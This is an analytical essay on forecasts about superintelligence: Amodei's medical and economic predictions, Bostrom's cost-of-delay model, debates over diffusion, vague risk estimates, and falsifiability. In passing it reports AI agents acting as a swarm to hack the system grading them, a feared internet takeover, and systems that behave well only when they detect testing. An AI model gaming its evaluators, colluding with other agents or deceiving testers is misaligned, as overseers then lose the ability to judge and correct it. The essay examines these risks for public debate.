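Dario Amodei defends the first two premises in detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), though as Anthropic's chief executive he has a commercial interest in them. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of one AI model. The model, which he calls "powerful AI", is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and can spend weeks on a task while directing laboratory robots or human staff. Powerful AI may fall short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, but a superintelligence should be able to do at least as much.

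Amodei thinks more intelligence helps only where nothing else is in shorter supply, just as an air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He lists five other things that can limit progress: the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, already have more theories than their accelerators can test.

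Amodei believes that biology's main shortage is talent, although the field seems to face most of these limits, since cells don't grow faster when the scientist is smarter. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also come late. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Because most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue many at once.

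If AI made such discoveries ten times as frequent, 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten years. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments can't begin until others have produced results.

He expects this compressed century to bring reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He presents these as guesses, and the trends he cites do not fully support the last two. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% fall would take about 148 years. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, but mostly because fewer children died. Doubling it again would require doctors to slow ageing, which nobody has yet done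 in humans. Amodei's evidence that they could includes drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%.

A tenfold speedup would also be hard to achieve. As in AI research, waiting for experiments limits the gain from faster thinking. If more than a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting, faster thinking alone cannot speed it up tenfold. Amodei's solution is to run many more projects at the same time, which would require far more laboratories, animals and eventually patients, unless AI also finds experiments that need fewer of them.

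### Trials, factories and institutions

Clinical trials are the most obvious obstacle. Amodei argued in 2024 that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need huge studies to detect such a small effect. As a rule of thumb, a trial of a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks excellent drugs could take about a year.

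The vaccines were unusually easy to test because the virus was spreading so fast that, within months, enough unvaccinated volunteers had fallen ill for researchers to measure the vaccines' effect. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease may take many years, however good the drug is, because researchers have to wait for the disease to appear. They could shorten the wait if they found early biological signs that reliably predicted the outcome, and Amodei suggests that such signs may be the most important thing missing from research on ageing.

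By June 2026 he was more worried about regulators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval system, and that without reform AI will "jam or overload" it. At that speed, a drug that entered the system three years after powerful AI arrived would reach patients in year ten or eleven, at or just past the end of his five-to-ten-year period. He wants regulators to prepare to accept comparison groups built from existing data, and AI simulations in place of some tests. The forecast therefore depends partly on new rules that governments may not adopt.

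Energy gives the first premise even less support. Amodei himself says that regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, even though it works well. A superintelligence might design a better reactor in a week, but people or robots would still have to make the steel, build the plant and connect it to the grid, and a government would have to allow it. He replies that such limits weaken with time. An AI system that cannot speed up an experiment may invent a different one, and a reactor that is cheaper and easier to approve would meet less resistance. This is a good reason to expect progress eventually, but not on a fixed schedule.

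He is less confident about poverty than about medicine, because economies depend heavily on human decisions and because corruption and weak institutions can defeat a good plan. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year, twice the rate that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. He says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. At 20% growth, his starting figure of about $2,000 would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is roughly $13,000, so the region would need at least ten years, and longer if its population kept growing.

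### Control, and how Amodei's position has changed

*Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world in which "everything goes right". Amodei writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get faster results, and that if the AI were unaligned, the discussion would return to risks. The essay therefore describes what people could gain if the third premise were true, but gives no evidence that it is.

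Amodei's 2026 essays address the risks. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he had warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wanted a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had worked together as a swarm and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

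In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models are far better for studying these problems, and he now thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

His medical forecast has barely changed. In 2024 he wrote that the cures might arrive in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI came early, or about 2031 to 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. That gives the same dates, even though he now wants AI to advance more slowly.

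In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects a full stop or pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, so it shouldn't be treated as fixed, and that the right choices could make it "very small".

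The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that careless developers can make the risk much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But a risk can depend on developers' choices and still be large whatever they choose. A surgeon's skill affects a patient's chance of survival, but some operations are dangerous even with the best surgeon. The third premise needs evidence that alignment methods will work on systems much more capable than any that exist, and the benefits of success are not evidence of that.

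### Who would receive the gains

The fourth premise does not require equality. If a superintelligence made a few people trillionaires and also gave everyone a cheap cancer vaccine, most people would be better off. Amodei is more hopeful about access to treatments than about the distribution of wealth. Health campaigns wiped out smallpox in the 1970s. A malaria vaccine that worked after one dose would be much easier to distribute than repeated treatment. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. In rich countries, he expects markets to lower prices and voters to demand access. Some people may refuse the new treatments, as some refuse vaccines now.

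Amodei is much less hopeful about how AI will affect power. In 2024 he saw "no strong reason" to believe that AI would inherently favour democracy and peace, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he warns that an economy could get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", and that AI could let someone seize power by surprise. A fully automated drone army might carry out illegal orders that human soldiers sometimes refuse. Fortune (2026) quotes him telling an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in the AI industry "almost by accident".

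His economic answer is redistribution. Rapid growth would give governments more to tax, and they could spend the money on a universal basic income or on investment accounts for every citizen. But this requires governments able and willing to tax the owners of AI. Workers have historically had some influence because employers needed their labour and states needed their taxes and military service. If AI systems supplied the labour, tax revenue and military force instead, citizens would have less to bargain with just when they depended most on redistribution. Democratic institutions could still protect them, but citizens' bargaining power would no longer do much to support those institutions.

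### Bostrom's calculation of the cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to save many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom weighs these deaths against the risk of catastrophe. He compares developing AGI to risky surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal, whereas other writers have likened it to Russian roulette.

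His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate a person would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then increases average remaining life if

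(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The arithmetic is correct. Even a 90% risk of extinction would leave an average of 140 years, more than three times as long as people have now.

Most of this result comes from the figure of 1,400 years. The table below shows the calculation for smaller gains. Its middle row uses Amodei's lifespan of 150 years, which would give a 30-year-old another 120. The last column allows for risk aversion, which Bostrom leaves out of the simple model and adds later. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so each extra year must be worth less to them than the one before. Bostrom models this with a standard formula, based on research in health economics, that values *T* years of life in proportion to *T* to the power 0.74.

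| Average years left if the launch succeeds | Highest risk worth taking if all years count equally | Highest risk worth taking with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 26% |
| 120 | 67% | 56% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 93% |

Risk aversion of this strength therefore changes the answer much less than how successful the medicine is assumed to be. All of the thresholds are still higher than the risk of human extinction that most people would accept, partly because the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it. Few people who want to halt AI development want to halt it permanently. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

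The numbers are much lower when the decision is whether to wait one more year. In Bostrom's model, each person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year before the launch. If the risk of catastrophe today is 20%, launching now gives everyone an 80% chance of a very long life. After a year's wait, 97.5% of people would still be alive, so waiting is better for the average person if a year of safety research can raise the chance of a safe launch above 0.80 ÷ 0.975, or 82%, which means lowering the risk from 20% to less than 18%.

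Even this overstates the harm of a short delay. Most people who die are old, and 62 million deaths a year is only about 0.75% of the world's population, less than a third of the rate in the model. At the real rate, a one-year delay would be justified if it lowered the risk from 20% to about 19.4%. Whether it would do so depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

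Bostrom's fuller models include safety research, a preference for benefits that come sooner, and improvements in quality of life. The best delay before launch is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, and if it is slow, because waiting achieves little. If the risk starts extremely high and safety research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch. Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In many of the cases he considers, he therefore favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

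Amodei wants developers to slow down before they reach that point. The argument that there is no second attempt supports this, since a finished system that tried to deceive its testers would be better at it than any earlier one. Bostrom's model includes safety tests, but a system fails them at random, with a probability proportional to the true risk. The model does not account for a system that behaves well because it detects that people are testing it.

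The paper also counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which leaves out values that matter to many people. On that basis, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 83 million lives, equal to about 16 months of ordinary deaths, and so could justify a delay of about that length. If the billions of people who might live in later centuries count too, the same reduction could justify a far longer delay. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2003, and in the forum version of the new paper he stresses that he has set this perspective aside. In a discussion thread about the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered.

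Consent is also missing, because the developers of a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone, whereas a heart patient can refuse an operation. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, who have more to lose. He argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours moving sooner. This argument addresses whether the gamble would be fair to the worst-off, but not whether anyone has the right to take it on behalf of people who object.

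Finally, AI weaker than superintelligence might provide much of the medicine. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source could make the best delay much longer, but he does not estimate how likely they are. Amodei's "country of geniuses" may not meet the stricter definitions of superintelligence. If it could still cure most diseases, postponing anything more powerful would lead to far fewer deaths than 170,000 a day.

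None of this shows that governments could carry out a good pause. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. Research might move into secret or military programmes, or computing power might build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Does great intelligence quickly yield great power?

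The arguments for benefit and for danger both assume that a highly intelligent system could soon change the physical world. A machine able to develop a century's worth of medicines in a decade could presumably develop a plague too. If slow experiments and scarce factories would hold back an AI takeover, they should also hold back cures, so anyone who promises rapid cures cannot dismiss a takeover as physically far-fetched. The obstacles differ in part, though. A cure needs trials, official approval and willing patients. A hostile system could ignore all of these, but people would be trying to stop it.

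In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the shared assumption. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to change the world through the same gradual process while people remain in charge of it. In a passage that Jonathan Stephens quotes, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

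Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan's slides on the essay illustrate it with programming. The large language model was an invention, and the AI code editor, a product built on it, was an innovation. Diffusion began when individuals used such products to make simple apps, and will continue as people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage moves at its own speed, and that in safety-critical fields diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do because institutions and regulators move slowly. They also think that exam and benchmark results are poor guides to economic effects. Passing a medical exam shows that a model can answer exam questions, which is a small part of a doctor's work.

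In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a related criticism of writers who treat AGI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. This doesn't quite apply to Amodei's essays, which list institutions among the limits on AI, but his dates depend on those institutions giving way within a few years.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes the popularity of their essay largely to people's wish that it were true. Even if that is true, it is not evidence against their argument. A better objection is that AI might help with its own diffusion, which earlier technologies could not do. When factories adopted electricity, people had to persuade the owners to install it, redesign the factories and train the staff. A sufficiently capable AI system might do all three. But it could not make a regulator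 approve the result or make a clinical trial finish early.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The result is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main claim is about what happens after a discovery. The obstacles they describe matter least in mathematics, because a proof doesn't require patients, factories or permits.

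Software is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. That is diffusion in years rather than decades, and it matters more than it would in another industry because these companies use the code to build better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that AI developers are the most eager users of their own products and that nobody has seen hospitals change so fast.

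AI has affected computer security just as quickly, with much more at stake. Amodei says that one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" in 2026. Attackers don't need a regulator's approval, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could do so without anyone adopting them.

If diffusion stays slow in medicine and fast in software, some of the dangers will arrive before most of the benefits. Amodei fears this combination, so he wants to speed up drug approval and slow down AI development. Both changes depend on governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown in September and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". But by November, according to Amodei, a White House accord had endorsed steps similar to his plan to place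 independent evaluators inside AI companies.

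## Why claims about superintelligence are often vague

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. The same month Coxon wrote in a post, quoted by International Business Times, that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If most major diseases still have no cure in 2036 and humanity is still here, neither statement would clearly be false, because "could" means only that something is possible.

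To check a forecast, people need to know which system it concerns and what outcome it predicts, by what date, under what conditions and with what probability. Public claims about superintelligence usually leave out at least one of these.

### Missing systems, outcomes, dates and conditions

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment. He does not define superintelligence, and an early commenter asked what the word meant. The definition affects the forecast because a system might meet a loose definition years before a strict one. Others just say "AI", which could include an ordinary chatbot that helps a terrorist design a virus. Hubinger did specify which kind of AI he meant. According to International Business Times, he considers the extinction risk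 from present chatbots low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself.

The outcome can be just as unclear. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which normally covers more than extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) avoids this ambiguity in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* by stating at the start that he uses the term only for human extinction caused by AI. Even then, readers could disagree about whether AI "caused" an extinction if people used AI to bring it about.

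Some forecasts say when people will make the decisions that determine an outcome, but not when the outcome will happen. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, sees about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, and thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide whether that happens. Irving doesn't say when the deaths would occur. Even if humanity were thriving in 2036, people might already have made a fatal mistake and not yet suffered the consequences.

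Unstated conditions can make people who agree appear to disagree. Suppose two people both think that an AI takeover is 50% likely if companies race ahead and 5% likely if governments slow them down, and that a slowdown is 80% likely. Their overall estimate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. If one tells a reporter "50%" and the other says "14%", they will seem to disagree even though they hold the same views on all these probabilities. Similarly, a commenter on a post by the political writer Richard Hanania notes that some reassuring forecasts may already assume that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. Using such a forecast to argue against regulation would be circular.

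### Words in place of numbers

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the CIA board that had worked on the text, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he gave his own estimate as about 65%. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

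Kent and a colleague drew up a table to prevent this:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They reserved the unmodified word "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues laughed at the scheme. Others objected that it gave language a bogus precision, and Kent eventually stopped trying to impose it. David Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

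Claims about AI depend heavily on the expressions that gave Kent trouble. Christiano opened a public lecture on 9 November 2026 by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to the transcript in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Two months earlier he had put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 15% over three years. On Kent's scale, 15% falls in the gap between "almost certainly not" and "probably not". Few people would use either phrase for a 15% chance of losing control of the world, and Kent noticed that "improbable" sounds too dismissive when an important event has a 30% chance. "High risk" avoids this problem by describing both how bad the event would be and how likely it is, but a listener can't work out the probability from it.

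"Could" is ambiguous in another way. Kent lists it as a synonym for "possible", but notes that it can also describe a capability, as in a statement that the Soviets could develop a certain radar. When a BBC presenter asked Hinton whether there was a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans", she presumably meant the chance that it would, but her question was literally about whether it would be able to. Someone might be sure that a superintelligence would be able to kill all humans and still think it very unlikely to do so.

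### Similar percentages for different events

The best-known public estimates come from posts, interviews, essays and lectures, and they don't share a common wording. Hubinger gave his in a post quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hinton was responding to that post in the BBC interview reported in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). A month later he gave the Guardian a wider range, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. Christiano gave another figure on a podcast, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Scher and colleagues quote older estimates from Amodei and from Yoshua Bengio, who, like Hinton, is a pioneer of neural networks.

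| Speaker | Event | By when | Stated condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None | Above 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Hinton, October 2026 | AI causes human extinction | The coming decades | None | 10% to 20% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date | None | About 50% |
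| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | None ("all things considered") | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano, 9 November 2026 | AI takeover | No separate date | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Some precautions; higher without them | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
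| Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | No date | None | 20% |
| Amodei, by 2025 | Something goes "catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation | No date | None | 10% to 25% |

The figures from Hinton, Hubinger and Amodei, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty, refer to very different claims, although International Business Times calls them "different numbers on the same claim". Amodei's 25% is for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, which could be human extinction or a collapse that left a billion survivors. His estimate is therefore compatible with almost any probability of extinction from close to zero up to 25%. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody, including the American president, can stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would count the event as a takeover even if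 nobody did.

The period a forecast covers matters as much as the outcome it predicts. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year, while a 10% chance every year is about 65% over a decade.

It is hard to tell from Christiano's figures whether he changed his mind. His estimate for one year seems to rise from 4% in September to 10% in November, and Constantin's headline puts it at "about 10%". But Christiano said "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which arguably fits 4% too. As a ratio, 4% is closer to 10% (2.5 times) than to 1% (4 times), though the difference between 4% and 1% is smaller. He had also switched from "loss of control" to "takeover", and he may not mean the same event by both. His other remarks that month suggest that he had become more worried, but the two figures alone don't establish it.

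People tend to drop the conditions when they repeat someone else's estimate. Christiano's 50% estimate assumed that AI would be built in the fastest and easiest way, and he said he hoped the real probability was much lower. Introducing the lectures, the podcast host Rob Wiblin first describes the risk as perhaps as high as 50% without significant additional precautions. A few lines later he refers to driving "this risk down from 50%", as if 50% were the current estimate.

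### Cures and abundance

The promises made for superintelligence are vague in the same way. There is no agreed list of diseases that AI would have to eliminate to "cure all diseases". The promise could require eliminating every rare disorder, or it might be enough for doctors to be able to treat the main causes of death. "Cure" could also mean a molecule that works in the laboratory or a treatment that most patients can get, which may come ten years later.

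Amodei's forecast that cancer deaths will fall by at least 95% is much easier to test, because national statistics could show it to be wrong. But the five to ten years he gives it begin when "powerful AI" arrives, and people may never agree on when that was. His more recent phrase, "most major diseases", is harder to check because neither "most" nor "major" has a threshold.

People who predict "abundance" don't usually say how they would measure it. If output per person doubled but nearly all the gain went to the owners of AI, average income would show abundance but the typical household's income would not. Machines might also make food and electronics almost free while land in central London stayed scarce. Adding numbers doesn't necessarily make a claim clearer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution,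 and maybe 10 times faster". Without a unit, nobody can tell whether "bigger" refers to incomes, jobs or something else.

### How wording changes survey answers

Survey respondents all answer the same question, which removes some confusion, but the question itself can be vague. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Extinction is only an example here, so a researcher who feared a permanent dictatorship and thought extinction impossible could honestly have answered 10%. Scher and colleagues report this wording accurately. Elsewhere they cite the same survey, among other sources, for a claim that this question does not support, that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI "causing human extinction".

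A similar question in another survey produced much more pessimistic answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of the respondents gave a chance above 10%. It describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040, so the difference probably comes more from who answered than from the wording. People would still disagree even if the wording were perfect. Hanania cites a 2022 survey in which experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.1% to 100%. They were all estimating the same outcome by the same date, although they may have made different assumptions about regulation.

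The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. In 2025 it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures, among other feats. But Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the survey had instead asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of three scenarios at the end of 2030. The experts were predicting each scenario's share of the votes, which is different from its probability. Someone who is sure that a candidate will get 55% of the vote in a two-way race should give that candidate a chance of winning close to 100%.

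The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two numbers can be. To adapt the example slightly, take an expert who considers rapid progress 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it does not. On average she should expect a vote share of

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

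If an expert with the same opinion of the panel answered 23%, that expert would consider rapid progress only about 4% likely. Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way and how many gave their own probability of rapid progress. At least one respondent, a superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments), admitted misreading the question.

Bouchard also criticised the scenarios for giving no option to panellists who expected less progress than the slowest one describes. That scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes.

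The institute corrected the report. It had a sensible reason for asking such an odd question, since people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but they will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute replied that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. titotal accepts these points and stresses that the criticism concerns only one of 18 questions, but would also have asked directly for the probability of rapid progress.

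### Why the vagueness persists

Much of the vagueness comes from real ignorance. No agreed theory turns facts about AI systems into a probability of disaster, and nothing comparable has happened before. Christiano said he had neither a quantitative model nor a reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which to estimate the chance of a new one. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, Irving used to put the risk somewhere between 10% and 90%, and eventually decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. His 50% therefore reflects ignorance, unlike the 50% people give to a fair coin, which they understand well.

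Audiences still want a number. Kent complained that when analysts called an estimate impossible, officials asked what they were paid for. Hinton faced gentler pressure on the BBC, where the presenter supplied the 10% figure. In NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he says that 1% would be "very foolish", that 10% seems not unreasonable and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The presenter had taken the figure from Hubinger's post, so Hinton's answer is not independent support for Hubinger's estimate.

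Nvidia's Jensen Huang complained that Hinton's number was based on neither science nor research. According to DoNews, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. Kent wanted numbers to replace phrases like "serious possibility", but Hinton was using a number to mean much the same as that phrase.

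Speakers' incentives also affect how they word their claims. Kent thought analysts looked for expressions that seemed definite but freed them from responsibility if they were wrong. Coxon says AI executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Other incentives favour alarm. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) repeats Gizmodo's observation that urgency helps some AI safety groups raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop there. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes a letter in which the former British minister Darren Jones mentions the suspicion that the warnings are "marketing hype" before a company sells shares to the public. Huang, by contrast, sells chips and would lose sales in a slowdown. Because these incentives push in opposite directions, readers can't correct for them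 by raising or lowering every estimate.

Some vagueness is defensible, because an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. When the BBC presenter asked how AI could kill everyone, Hinton at first declined to speculate because there were "so many ways of doing it" (The Poke, *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity*, 2026). Similarly, an amateur playing chess against Stockfish can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict a single move. But the amateur's confidence rests on a long record of games and on rules that define checkmate. Forecasters of superintelligence have nothing equivalent. They can still define the outcome they predict and state whether a slowdown would change their estimate, even if they don't know what weapon an AI would use. It is harder to demand a date from them, because someone may have good reasons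 to think that a superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing when anyone will build one.

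## Whether the claims can be falsified

A forecast can be clear and still be impossible to check in any useful way. "Everyone will be dead a year after the first superintelligence starts running" gives an outcome and a deadline, but if it came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it. Some critics go further and call the danger argument unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it, and conclude that it isn't science.

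### Popper's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability in the 1930s as the mark of a scientific theory. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. Popper's favourite example was Einstein's general relativity, which implies that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds. Astronomers tested this prediction by photographing stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919. If they had found no bending, that would have been strong evidence against the theory.

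Popper contrasted Einstein with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. In Popper's example, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Adler can say that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and that the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Because Adler's theory fits both men equally well, it could not have predicted what either would do.

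Whether a claim can be falsified also depends on its logical form. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no search can refute "there is a black swan somewhere", because the swan could always be somewhere not yet searched. The claim becomes falsifiable if it specifies a place and time, as in "there is a black swan on this lake today", which can be checked in an afternoon.

Popper used falsifiability to separate science from other kinds of thought, not truth from falsehood. The Greek philosophers who believed that matter consists of atoms had no way to test the idea, but experiments bore out the core of it more than two thousand years later.

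### Refutation, timely tests and evidence

Calling a claim unfalsifiable can conflate three questions: whether any observation could refute it, whether people could make that observation early enough to act on it, and whether the evidence they already have supports it. The answers can differ sharply. In 1942, during the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion could set off a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. The claim that it would was falsifiable, because physicists could test it by exploding a bomb, but that test could not help them decide whether to explode one. They relied instead on a calculation showing that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than nuclear reactions could replace it. The physics behind the calculation had already held up in many safe experiments.

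"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is falsifiable in Popper's sense. It would be false if someone built a superintelligence with something like present methods and people carried on living beside it. The claim sets no deadline, so refuting it would take a while. A defender could reply after a month that the machine was still quietly building its factories, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to do, but that reply would not be credible after a century. People can test the claim only by building a superintelligence, and if the claim is true, the test will kill everyone.

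The claim that superintelligence will be safe is no easier to test. A catastrophe would refute it, but too late for anyone to act on the result. Even if people survived a permanent takeover by AI systems, they would know the claim was false but could do nothing about it. A good safety record would not fully prove the claim either, because a system that had behaved well for fifty years might still behave badly later.

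A claim that superintelligence "could" kill everyone is even harder to refute. So is an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, because it is consistent with both extinction and survival.

Neither side can safely test its claims by building a superintelligence, so both rely on evidence available beforehand. Those who expect danger cite small experiments in which training produced the wrong goal, and an analogy with evolution. Developers' growing control over weaker systems is the main evidence for safety. Neither side has anything like the well-tested physics that settled whether an atomic bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

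### The charge against the danger argument

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI, made an early version of the charge in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay for the firm. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how people would know they were getting close to danger. He complained that people usually answered that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen. He also called the belief in AI risk a cult and suggested that people who study the subject for a living are paid to be alarmed.

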